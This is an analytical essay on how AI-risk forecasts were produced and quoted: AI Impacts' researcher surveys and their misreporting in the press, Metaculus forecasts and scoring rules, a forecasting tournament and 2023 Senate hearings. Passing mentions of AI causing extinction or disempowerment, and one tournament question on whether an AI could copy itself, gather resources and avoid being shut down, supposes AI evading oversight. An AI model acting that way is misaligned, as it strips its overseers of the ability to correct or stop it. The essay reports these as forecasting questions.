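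The wording of the question affected the results even more than the arithmetic did. In 2022, the combined date was 29 years away, or 2051, for participants asked to supply years, and 46 years away, or 2068, for those asked to supply probabilities. In the next survey, in 2023, the two groups' answers were 17 and 34 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote that they didn't know which version was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

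The gap was even larger when AI Impacts asked about jobs instead of tasks. "Full automation of labour" means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. The 2022 forecast for full automation was 2164, a century after the forecast for human-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and offer several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed. The question about jobs followed questions about particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and considering real cases may make people more cautious. Some participants may also have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

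Grace disclosed from the start that the 2059 date left out the job answers, and called the omission biased. She also wrote that the timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016, referring to the waiting time, which fell from 45 years to 37. Because six years had passed, the date itself moved only from 2061 to 2059.

### How the sentence travelled

Grace published the first results on 4 August 2022 and labeled the extinction answers "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%". P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. AI Impacts later listed ten places that had cited the survey, including The Economist, Vox, Bloomberg, Politico and several New York Times pieces.

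On 8 March 2023, AI Impacts posted *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, which showed all respondents' answers to the outcomes question in order. The post warned that a median of 5 per cent doesn't mean that 5 per cent of researchers expect disaster. It also reported that the share of people who thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not had risen from 3 per cent in 2016 to 9 per cent, a change the median does not show.

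The figure got its main publicity the next day, in a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology and appeared in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. The Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) describes the event as a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers. In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris tells the audience that half of AI researchers see a chance of 10 per cent or more that humans go extinct because we can't control AI. He then asks whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

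Harris kept the question's stated cause, loss of control, but dropped the alternative of "severe disempowerment", so he presented every answer as a forecast of extinction. He also presented 81 conference authors as half of a profession. In an interview after the talk, the journalist Kara Swisher challenged him, pointing out that the figure came from one question with about 150 answers in a survey without peer review. He replied, "Don't trust one survey," according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*.

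Harris and Raskin wrote *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) with the historian Yuval Noah Harari for the New York Times of 24 March. The essay opens with the plane and cites only that survey. The three writers restored the words about disempowerment, in brackets, but wrote that over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had been asked the question, and that half had given 10 per cent or more. The whole survey had roughly 700 respondents, and AI Impacts had chosen people for their conference papers, wherever they worked. The essay also attributes the risk to future AI systems in general. That matches the extinction question, but its median was 5 per cent, so fewer than half of its 149 respondents can have said 10 or more. Harari and colleagues seem to have combined the answer to one question with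 the wording of another. A charitable reader could say that they rounded up the 48 per cent from the outcomes question.

NBC's version was closer to the survey. Its anchor, Lester Holt, reported that nearly half of those surveyed gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, which matches the responses to the outcomes question. Raskin then made the plane comparison.

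In April the South African technology site Stuff (2023) repeated the essay's figure in a column about Harari. On 25 April the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter, used it in TIME. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) imagines that half of all astronomers give an asteroid a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. He first writes that a survey found half of AI researchers give AI the same chance, and later that "half of all AI researchers" do. The article again leaves out disempowerment and the size of the sample.

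BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, omitted the probability altogether. It implies that half of researchers think extinction is possible. That share is alarming but too low, since three-quarters of those who answered the outcomes question gave the worst outcome a probability above zero.

None of these retellings mentioned how much probability the same people had given to good outcomes. On average they gave 24 per cent to "extremely good" and 14 per cent to "extremely bad". In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin counted 110 people who gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50 per cent chance and only 50 who gave an extremely bad one at least that chance. He parodied the headline by suggesting it might as well be that AI leads to paradise.

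Giansiracusa (2023) objected to the plane comparison the day after the essay appeared, arguing that engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from well-understood physics and plenty of data, while the AI numbers were "just made-up". Sundin compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. The comparison with a plane also leaves out the benefits of AI, since passengers who refuse to board lose only a trip, while many of the surveyed researchers thought that AI might go extremely well.

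Some later accounts understated the surveys' results and others overstated them. In 2024 Gizmodo reported that roughly half of the optimists in the next survey gave extinction a non-zero chance, but 48 per cent of them had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile from the same year, says the researchers "all agree" that AI safety research should get more priority, but only 70 per cent did. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page supporting a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes the 48 per cent correctly but attributes it to all 738 respondents. By then British officials had also cited the survey in footnotes to their papers for the Bletchley summit.

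### The critics, and a second try at the same questions

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim in April 2023 and found that it came from the answers of 81 people. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt cited her count in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, called the claim false, and asked the New York Times and TIME for corrections. Sundin followed in May.

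AI Impacts ran a much larger version of the survey that October. It collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues, the original two plus ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It offered participants $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 replied, or 15 per cent. AI Impacts also added a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years. Grace and colleagues released the results in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which had published the 2016 survey, later published them.

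| Question | 2022: answers | Median | Mean | 2023: answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes: "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar, from loss of control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | not asked | | | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

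The objection that the subsample was small has the best answer. The survey assigned the loss-of-control question at random, so the 162 people who answered it were a fair sample of the 738. With so few people, the sampling error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the true share giving 10 per cent or more, among people willing to answer, could have been anywhere from 42 to 58 per cent. Mitchell was right that the claim rested on 81 people, but when 661 people answered in 2023, the share was nearly the same, at 51 per cent.

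The odd result of 2022 recurred in the larger sample. The question about loss of control got a higher median answer than the question about AI in general, and this time the difference in means was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. So people seem to give a higher probability when the question names a cause. Harris quoted the figure from the version of the question that gets the highest answer.

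Sundin's main objection was that the survey had a response rate of 4 per cent, which he got by dividing the 162 people who answered the loss-of-control question by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted. But the software didn't show that question to most of the 4,271. The correct rate is 17 per cent, and whether that is low depends on the comparison. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's October 2025 reply to critics, cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 per cent, and an expected rate of about 10 per cent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. It also cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53 per cent more respondents than AI Impacts' survey but a response rate of 4 per cent.

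The harder question is whether the people who didn't reply think differently. AI Impacts has several pieces of evidence that worried researchers did not flood the survey:

- The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress.
- About 95 per cent of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, so people did not walk out when they saw the extinction questions. Even if the least worried had been the ones who left, the median would still have been 5 per cent.
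- People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 per cent as everyone else. Only about 10 per cent of respondents called the subject a particular interest.
- Researchers who did their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to give higher risks, which would push the published figure down.

I think the third of these is the strongest. But if people who have barely considered the subject say 5 per cent, that figure may just be what a polite, numerate person writes down for something that sounds possible but unlikely.

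None of these checks can measure the views of the 85 per cent who did not reply. If only a quarter of them would have said 10 per cent or more, compared with half of those who replied, the share among everyone invited would be about 29 per cent. The phrase "half of AI researchers" is therefore accurate only if those who did not reply held similar views to those who did, but "a substantial minority" would be accurate even with a difference this large.

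Another dispute concerns who counts as an AI researcher. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face (not the Mitchell mentioned earlier), complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (January 2024) that AI Impacts had left out conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to accept. The 2023 survey partly answers her complaint. It added four venues, though still no ethics conferences, and respondents from the original two conferences held much the same views as the full sample.

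Weiss-Blatt objected that the extinction questions set no time limit and didn't define "disempowerment". The 2023 version with a 100-year limit got a median answer of 5 per cent, so the missing deadline doesn't seem to have mattered much. The undefined term is a bigger problem. AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that some participants wrote in other kinds of disaster. Shortening the finding to "extinction", as Harris and Tegmark did, therefore overstates it.

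Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in 2023 and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he disliked having to assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist. That is a fair criticism of the outcomes question, but the extinction questions don't require that assumption, and respondents' answers to them were at least as high.

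Dietterich also doubted that participants were analyzing risk carefully. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, largely agree with their critics on this point. They write that their participants are experts in AI who are not known to be good at forecasting, and that such large effects from wording are evidence that the answers may be inaccurate. They cite an experiment in which college graduates gave risks of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X".

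Grace replies in the FAQ that this has happened only once, and that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. She assumes that people already have a figure in mind and round it, but the experiment suggests that many of them make one up on the spot.

Her better argument is that the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which holds even if the numbers are inaccurate. The survey is good evidence of what researchers think but weak evidence of how likely extinction is. In 2023 Harris and Tegmark both used it as evidence of how likely extinction is. Harris's plane analogy compared the participants to engineers, and Tegmark's asteroid analogy compared them to astronomers, who can calculate such risks.

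Weiss-Blatt's remaining criticism was that AI Impacts' staff and funders shared a belief in AI risk. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces against the case for extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied. In the FAQ, she adds that nobody had a reason to please a funder because money for this sort of work has been easy to find. That is hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' shortage of money at the end of 2022. Her evidence on method is more convincing because AI Impacts published the anonymised answers, so anyone can recalculate the figures, as Weiss-Blatt did.

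### Other samples and other wordings

Unexpectedly, after a year of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and public warnings, the extinction medians did not change in 2023, and the share giving at least 10 per cent on the outcomes question fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The 2023 figure for the claim about "half of AI researchers" is between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked an online forum for newer surveys (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), and Grace replied that the fourth round's results should be out soon. In October 2025 she still described them as "coming soon", and they do not seem to have appeared since.

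Other groups have got lower numbers with different wording. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a similar question about extremely bad outcomes and found a median of 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for AI Impacts. They used a different definition of human-level machine intelligence, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on language technology, asking whether they agreed with statements but not asking for probabilities. A little over a third agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This may be consistent with AI Impacts' results, since someone who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance could reasonably decline to call it plausible. Improve the News described a third of researchers as "warning" of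 a major catastrophe, though they had only agreed that one was plausible.

### How good the dates have been

Extinction forecasts can't be checked, but some of the survey's forecasts of when AI would manage certain tasks can. In 2023 AI Impacts published Patrick Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey, which had asked about 32 such tasks. Levermore judged that AI had managed ten of them by then, while the forecasts implied about nine. The experts were about right on how many tasks AI would manage, but only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting which ones. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.21, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

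The date for human-level machine intelligence has been much less stable. It moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060 (after a small correction to the 2022 figure), then came forward 13 years, to 2047, in the 14 months to October 2023. Over those 14 months, the dates for the 32 tasks came forward by only one year on average, and 11 of them got later. If participants had based the general date on the task dates, the two should have moved together. More likely, ChatGPT changed their sense of where AI was heading, and they revised the vaguer forecast to match.

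Participants in the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals by 2045, and of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem by 2050. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also a prize problem, found with Anthropic's Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified the proof the next day.

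So AI reached this point about 24 years before the date by which participants gave it a 50% chance. One early arrival wouldn't discredit such a forecast, but these were two of the six tasks that participants expected to take longest, and both came about two decades early. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof and an AI system can try again until it passes. The evidence is more mixed for another forecast, that AI would take 19 years to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that leading models given Epoch's own research tasks still tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to identify the key findings.

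## Prediction platforms and a forecasting tournament in 2023

AI Impacts asked each researcher for an opinion once and has no way to reward those who turn out to be right. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute both score people on accuracy and let them update their forecasts, which should in principle make the results more accurate than a survey's. But on the two questions people most wanted answered in 2023, when general AI would arrive and whether it would kill everyone, neither organisation had outcomes to score forecasts against. Their forecasts also differed from each other, by decades in one case.

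### How Metaculus pools and scores forecasts

Anyone with a Metaculus account can submit a forecast on a question and revise it until the question closes. Forecasters give a single probability for a yes-or-no question and spread probability over the possible dates for a question about a date. Metaculus combines these forecasts into the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent entries more weight.

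Suppose five people have forecast a question, and their answers from oldest to newest are 20, 30, 30, 60 and 70 per cent. The unweighted median is 30 per cent. If the two newest answers each count three times as much as each of the others, the median becomes 60 per cent.

Metaculus calculates its Community Prediction from each person's latest forecast. It numbers these forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, the 60 or so most recent forecasts get about half of the total weight. The Community Prediction therefore reacts quickly to news, but it reflects far fewer opinions than the number of forecasters suggests.

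Metaculus scores forecasters with a logarithmic rule. For a yes-or-no question the basic version, the Baseline score, works out as:

score = 100 × (1 + log2(p))

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0. A forecast of 80 per cent earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that forecasters get the highest score on average by giving the probability they believe. Someone who believes 80 per cent can expect 28 points on average from forecasting 80, but only 21 from forecasting 90. A second score, the Peer score, compares each forecast with everyone else's on the same question.

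Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, meaning declare the answer. They try to follow the written criteria as they would a contract. If they can't establish what happened, they resolve the question as "Ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, they annul the question, an option they added in April 2023. Nobody gets a score in either case. For a few especially important questions, Metaculus appoints a person or panel in advance to decide the answer.

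### The first weakly general AI system

In January 2020 Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted the question that became Metaculus's best-known forecast about AI. (The user is apparently Anthony Aguirre, the co-founder.) Metaculus (2023) defined the target as "a single unified software system" that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
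- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working only from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

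"Unified" means that one system must do all four and be able, for example, to explain its answers. A companion question about "general" AI uses harder tests.

A system could pass all four tests without being able to do anyone's job, so the forecast is of little use to a minister who wants to know when AI will match people in general. The wording of press reports obscured this. A summary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, described the forecast as one for "a weak human-like AI".

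The Community Prediction has moved a great deal:

| When | First weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| Spring 2022 | | mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022, before ChatGPT | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
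| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported in spring 2023 that the forecast date for general AI had moved about 25 years closer in one year, and thought advances in language models were the likely reason. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* shows that 17 years of that shift had already happened by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT and GPT-4 can therefore account for at most nine years of the shift, and for about two years on the weaker question.

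AI systems have improved enormously since spring 2023, yet the expected date on the weaker Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, is later than it was then. The median was two years away in December 2024, in October 2025 and again in June 2026, when it was 23 June 2028. The question is still open, and the most recent forecast is 3 September 2027, with a one-in-four chance of a date before 23 September 2026 and a one-in-four chance of a date after 1 November 2029.

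Some people think AI has nearly met the criteria. In a February 2026 post relayed by Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. These results don't satisfy the question because it requires a single system to meet all the criteria, though newer models could presumably do everything the older ones did.

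The Turing test is also open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from May 2023, called it the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to expose the machine. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, in a very different format, so nobody can now win the medal that the criterion mentions. Metaculus administrators have had to infer the standard from old transcripts, in which judges asked the chatbots Winograd-style questions. Metaculus resolved a smaller question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as Ambiguous in March 2025.

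Forecasters on the main question therefore have to predict what AI can do, when somebody will bother to run a frontier model through a 1980s video game under the stated limits, and when an administrator will accept the result. The last two probably explain much of the drift since 2023. They also mean the forecast date can't be read as a measure of how fast AI is improving.

### A question that closes in 2200

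Forecasting platforms work because people find out when they are wrong, but on distant questions they find out too late to improve, if at all. Metaculus also warns that writing a good question "only gets harder the farther the question looks into the future".

Metaculus's scoring rules also give users almost no reason, apart from interest in the subject, to think hard about the platform's most quoted AI forecast. The question about weakly general AI is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200, and Metaculus averages each person's score over a question's whole scheduled life. If a question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. This stops people from gaining on a question like "Will someone land on the Moon before 2030?" by forecasting nearly 100 per cent at first, when only a yes could settle it, and lowering the figure later. The highest possible Baseline score on a date question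 is 183. If the system arrives in September 2027, about 7.6 years into a 180-year question, someone who had forecast the date perfectly from the first day would get 183 × 7.6 ÷ 180, or roughly 8 points, while the typical forecaster gets 14 points on an ordinary question of this type.

Metaculus has a good record on questions that have resolved. For those that resolved in 2021, its Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.108 (lower is better). A separate Metaculus forecast that gave more weight to people with better records scored 0.107, almost no improvement, and Metaculus retired it in 2024. Metaculus has also analysed its AI forecasts as a separate group, but such an analysis can include only resolved questions, which are mostly about the next few months or years. The record shows that a crowd of volunteers can predict next year's unemployment rate or the outcome of a rocket launch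 quite well, but not whether the same people can predict when general AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute built its tournament partly to find out how well short-range skill carries over to long-range questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results on 10 July 2023. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants, one of superforecasters and the other of experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. The results cover 169 people, fewer than the Institute had announced at its launch.

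The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament with four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The Institute paid participants for accurate forecasts on questions whose outcomes would become known. It also paid for written explanations that made other participants' forecasts more accurate, which gave people a financial reason to share what they knew.

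The tournament defined its terms much more tightly than AI Impacts had. A catastrophe meant that at least 10 per cent of all humans died within five years. Extinction meant that the population fell to 5,000 or fewer. Both had to happen by 2100. The median answers were:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
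| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last two rows are only the AI specialists. Their 3 per cent is close to the 5 per cent median in AI Impacts' surveys, even though the tournament left out "severe disempowerment", which probably made its criteria harder to meet. The superforecasters' figure is about an eighth of the AI specialists', and the two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament.

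According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on long-term risks, very few participants updated their views during four months of argument, despite the money on offer. It also says that the people who were best at predicting what others would say, the skill that reciprocal scoring rewards, gave lower risk estimates in every category. This supports the superforecasters only weakly, since people can know what others believe and still be wrong about AI.

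The two groups also differed on timing. The superforecasters gave about a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that general AI existed, and a 21 per cent chance that he would by 2050. On the day they submitted these final forecasts, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. The definitions differ, but the gap is still very wide, so a policymaker who relied on forecasters would have had to choose between the two groups.

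### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Institute tried again in April and May 2023, on a smaller scale. It recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought the danger was substantial, then paid them to work out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had referred many of the concerned participants to the Institute. So neither group represents a wider population, and the gap between them, about 20 percentage points, reflects whom the Institute picked.

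The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds about the distant future. The best candidate was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between participants' forecasts.

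The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the concerned group 40 per cent, to AI having severe effects in that period, such as a collapse in population, very low wellbeing or extinction. Many of the sceptics seem to have thought that serious harm from AI was plausible but unlikely this century. That difference over timing was still important for a government deciding what to do in 2023, but both groups took the risk seriously.

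### What happened to the near-term forecasts

The tournament included many questions that would resolve within a few years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on the 38 questions, about AI and other subjects, that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. This removes the simplest reason for preferring the superforecasters' extinction figure, that they were better at forecasting.

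On AI, both groups had expected too little. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to the scores that AI systems went on to reach in three standard tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

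In each case the superforecasters gave the actual outcome less than half the probability that the experts did. Three tests are a small sample, and language models tend to improve on all such tests together, so the superforecasters' low estimates are closer to one mistake than to three independent ones.

The Institute's later work has found the same pattern. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed its forecasts and several others in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had done better but were still too slow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end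 of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, four times out of five, and the systems reached that level in April.

Todd has an interest in this conclusion, having argued in March 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, but he also lists his own wrong forecasts. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and the score was 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

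These errors cast doubt on the 0.38 per cent estimate but do not show what it should be instead. If the estimate was low because the superforecasters thought general AI was a long way off, faster progress should raise it. The test scores have little bearing on it if the superforecasters instead believed that people would keep control of such systems, or that killing all but 5,000 humans is extremely hard.

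The experts haven't converged on an early date either. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether current predictions can be scored, reports the panel's survey of April and May 2026. The survey defined general AI as a system that outperforms the top 10 per cent of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median date was 2050. In June 2026, Metaculus's date for general AI was 17 years earlier. The panel's definition is far more demanding, which may explain most of the difference. Lee contrasts the panel's definition with that year's *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining the term.

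### Who quoted them in 2023

The Economist covered the tournament in *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* (2023), published the day the results came out. The article began with Enrico Fermi's wager about whether the first nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere, and quoted the extinction statement that AI executives had signed in May. Its subtitle described professional superforecasters as "more optimistic about the future than AI experts". Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* repeated the AI medians from The Economist for readers interested in internet governance.

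Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about 1 in 260, while Tristan Harris was telling audiences that half of AI researchers believed it was 1 in 10. People who thought the alarm was overdone could have cited the lower figure, but few seem to have done so. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post, preferred the superforecasters' estimate because of their record, but noted that both they and the experts ranked AI high among the threats to humanity. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that had organised the extinction statement, listed The Economist's article in its newsroom.

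An event with a 0.38 per cent chance of killing nearly all of the world's eight billion people would cause about 30 million deaths in expectation, and a government could reasonably treat that as grounds for action. The tournament's forecast is therefore of little use to someone who thinks fears of extinction are fantasy, while someone who wants urgent regulation can cite the survey's higher number.

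Press interest returned when the near-term forecasts failed. Vox published *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) and wrote in the subheading that they "were all wrong". That is harsh but understandable for the AI questions, though it doesn't describe the results on all 38 questions.

### Why the survey travelled further

In the spring of 2023, Metaculus's forecast dates appeared mostly on technology sites, while the survey reached NBC, TIME and the opinion pages of the New York Times.

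Some people may have been reluctant to cite Metaculus partly because its forecasters are anonymous and need no credentials. Harris's aeroplane comparison and Tegmark's asteroid comparison both depended on the estimates coming from relevant experts, so neither would have worked with users of a forecasting website. The Metaculus question page for weakly general AI also doesn't look authoritative. In October 2025, its user-submitted "key factors" included an AI enrolling at an art university in Vienna. AI Impacts' respondents were anonymous too, but all of them had published at leading conferences. British officials still cited Metaculus in their summit papers in October 2023.

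Metaculus's unfamiliar method seems a weaker explanation. Recency-weighted medians are hard to explain on television, but so are the gamma distributions AI Impacts used to calculate its 2059 date, and journalists left that method out. The Decoder and the Lifeboat Foundation's repost did much the same with Metaculus.

Late publication reduced the attention the tournament received. Participants had finished by 31 October 2022, but the Institute took more than eight months to release the results. They came out after the pause letter, the first Senate hearing and the extinction statement, when the survey's "10 per cent" was already the familiar figure. Timing can't explain why Metaculus was neglected, since anyone could look up its forecasts at any time.

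The most likely reason is that Metaculus offered a different kind of number. A date for "weakly general AI" doesn't measure how dangerous it would be. Metaculus did have questions about catastrophe, but it split them into conditional steps. In June 2026 its forecasts were 25 per cent that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI, and 30 per cent that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will kill at least 95 per cent of people. To get a risk of near-extinction, a journalist would have to find the chance of a global catastrophe and multiply all three. This is a sensible way to forecast, but it doesn't directly produce a figure for a headline, whereas the survey supplied a single percentage, from AI researchers, about human extinction.

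## Numbers in the United States Senate, May to December 2023

Nobody who spoke at the Senate's two best-known AI hearings of 2023 mentioned AI Impacts' survey, Epoch or Metaculus, although a figure from the survey reached NBC, TIME and the New York Times that spring. A Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, held the hearings on 16 May and 25 July. Witnesses also filed longer written statements, which had room for more evidence.

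Senators heard many numbers. The ones attributed to a named outside source were about topics such as jobs, newspapers and wages. The numbers about dangerous AI were the witnesses' own estimates.

### Senators try ChatGPT

At the hearing on 16 May, senators often cited ChatGPT's own output as evidence. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), published that day by the news site Tech Policy Press, shows that the hearing began with a recording that sounded like Blumenthal. Software had cloned his voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a Minnesota polling station, and it sent voters to a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn had asked for a song in the style of Garth Brooks. Mazie Hirono's staff had asked for a speech on abortion rights in her style, and it was good enough that she joked about no longer needing them. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's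 senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the public had barely noticed the technology then.

People who had spent the week doing this did not need a chart of training compute to believe that AI was advancing fast. ChatGPT seems to have been the main reason they believed it before anyone testified.

Some speakers did cite research, though on narrower subjects. Hawley described a new paper by MIT and Google researchers that found a language model trained on a group's usual news sources could predict how that group would answer opinion polls. He asked what political campaigns would do with such a tool. Klobuchar cited a Northwestern University prediction that by 2025 the country would have lost a third of the newspapers it had two decades earlier. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI systems, mentioned that NewsGuard had counted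 about 50 websites written by bots.

The senators and witnesses discussed extinction for a few minutes, and nobody put a probability on it. Blumenthal read out a line by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest worry, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, and Altman then said that the industry could cause significant harm to the world in many different ways. Later John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone and asked what rules they would make, so they didn't have to say how likely that was.

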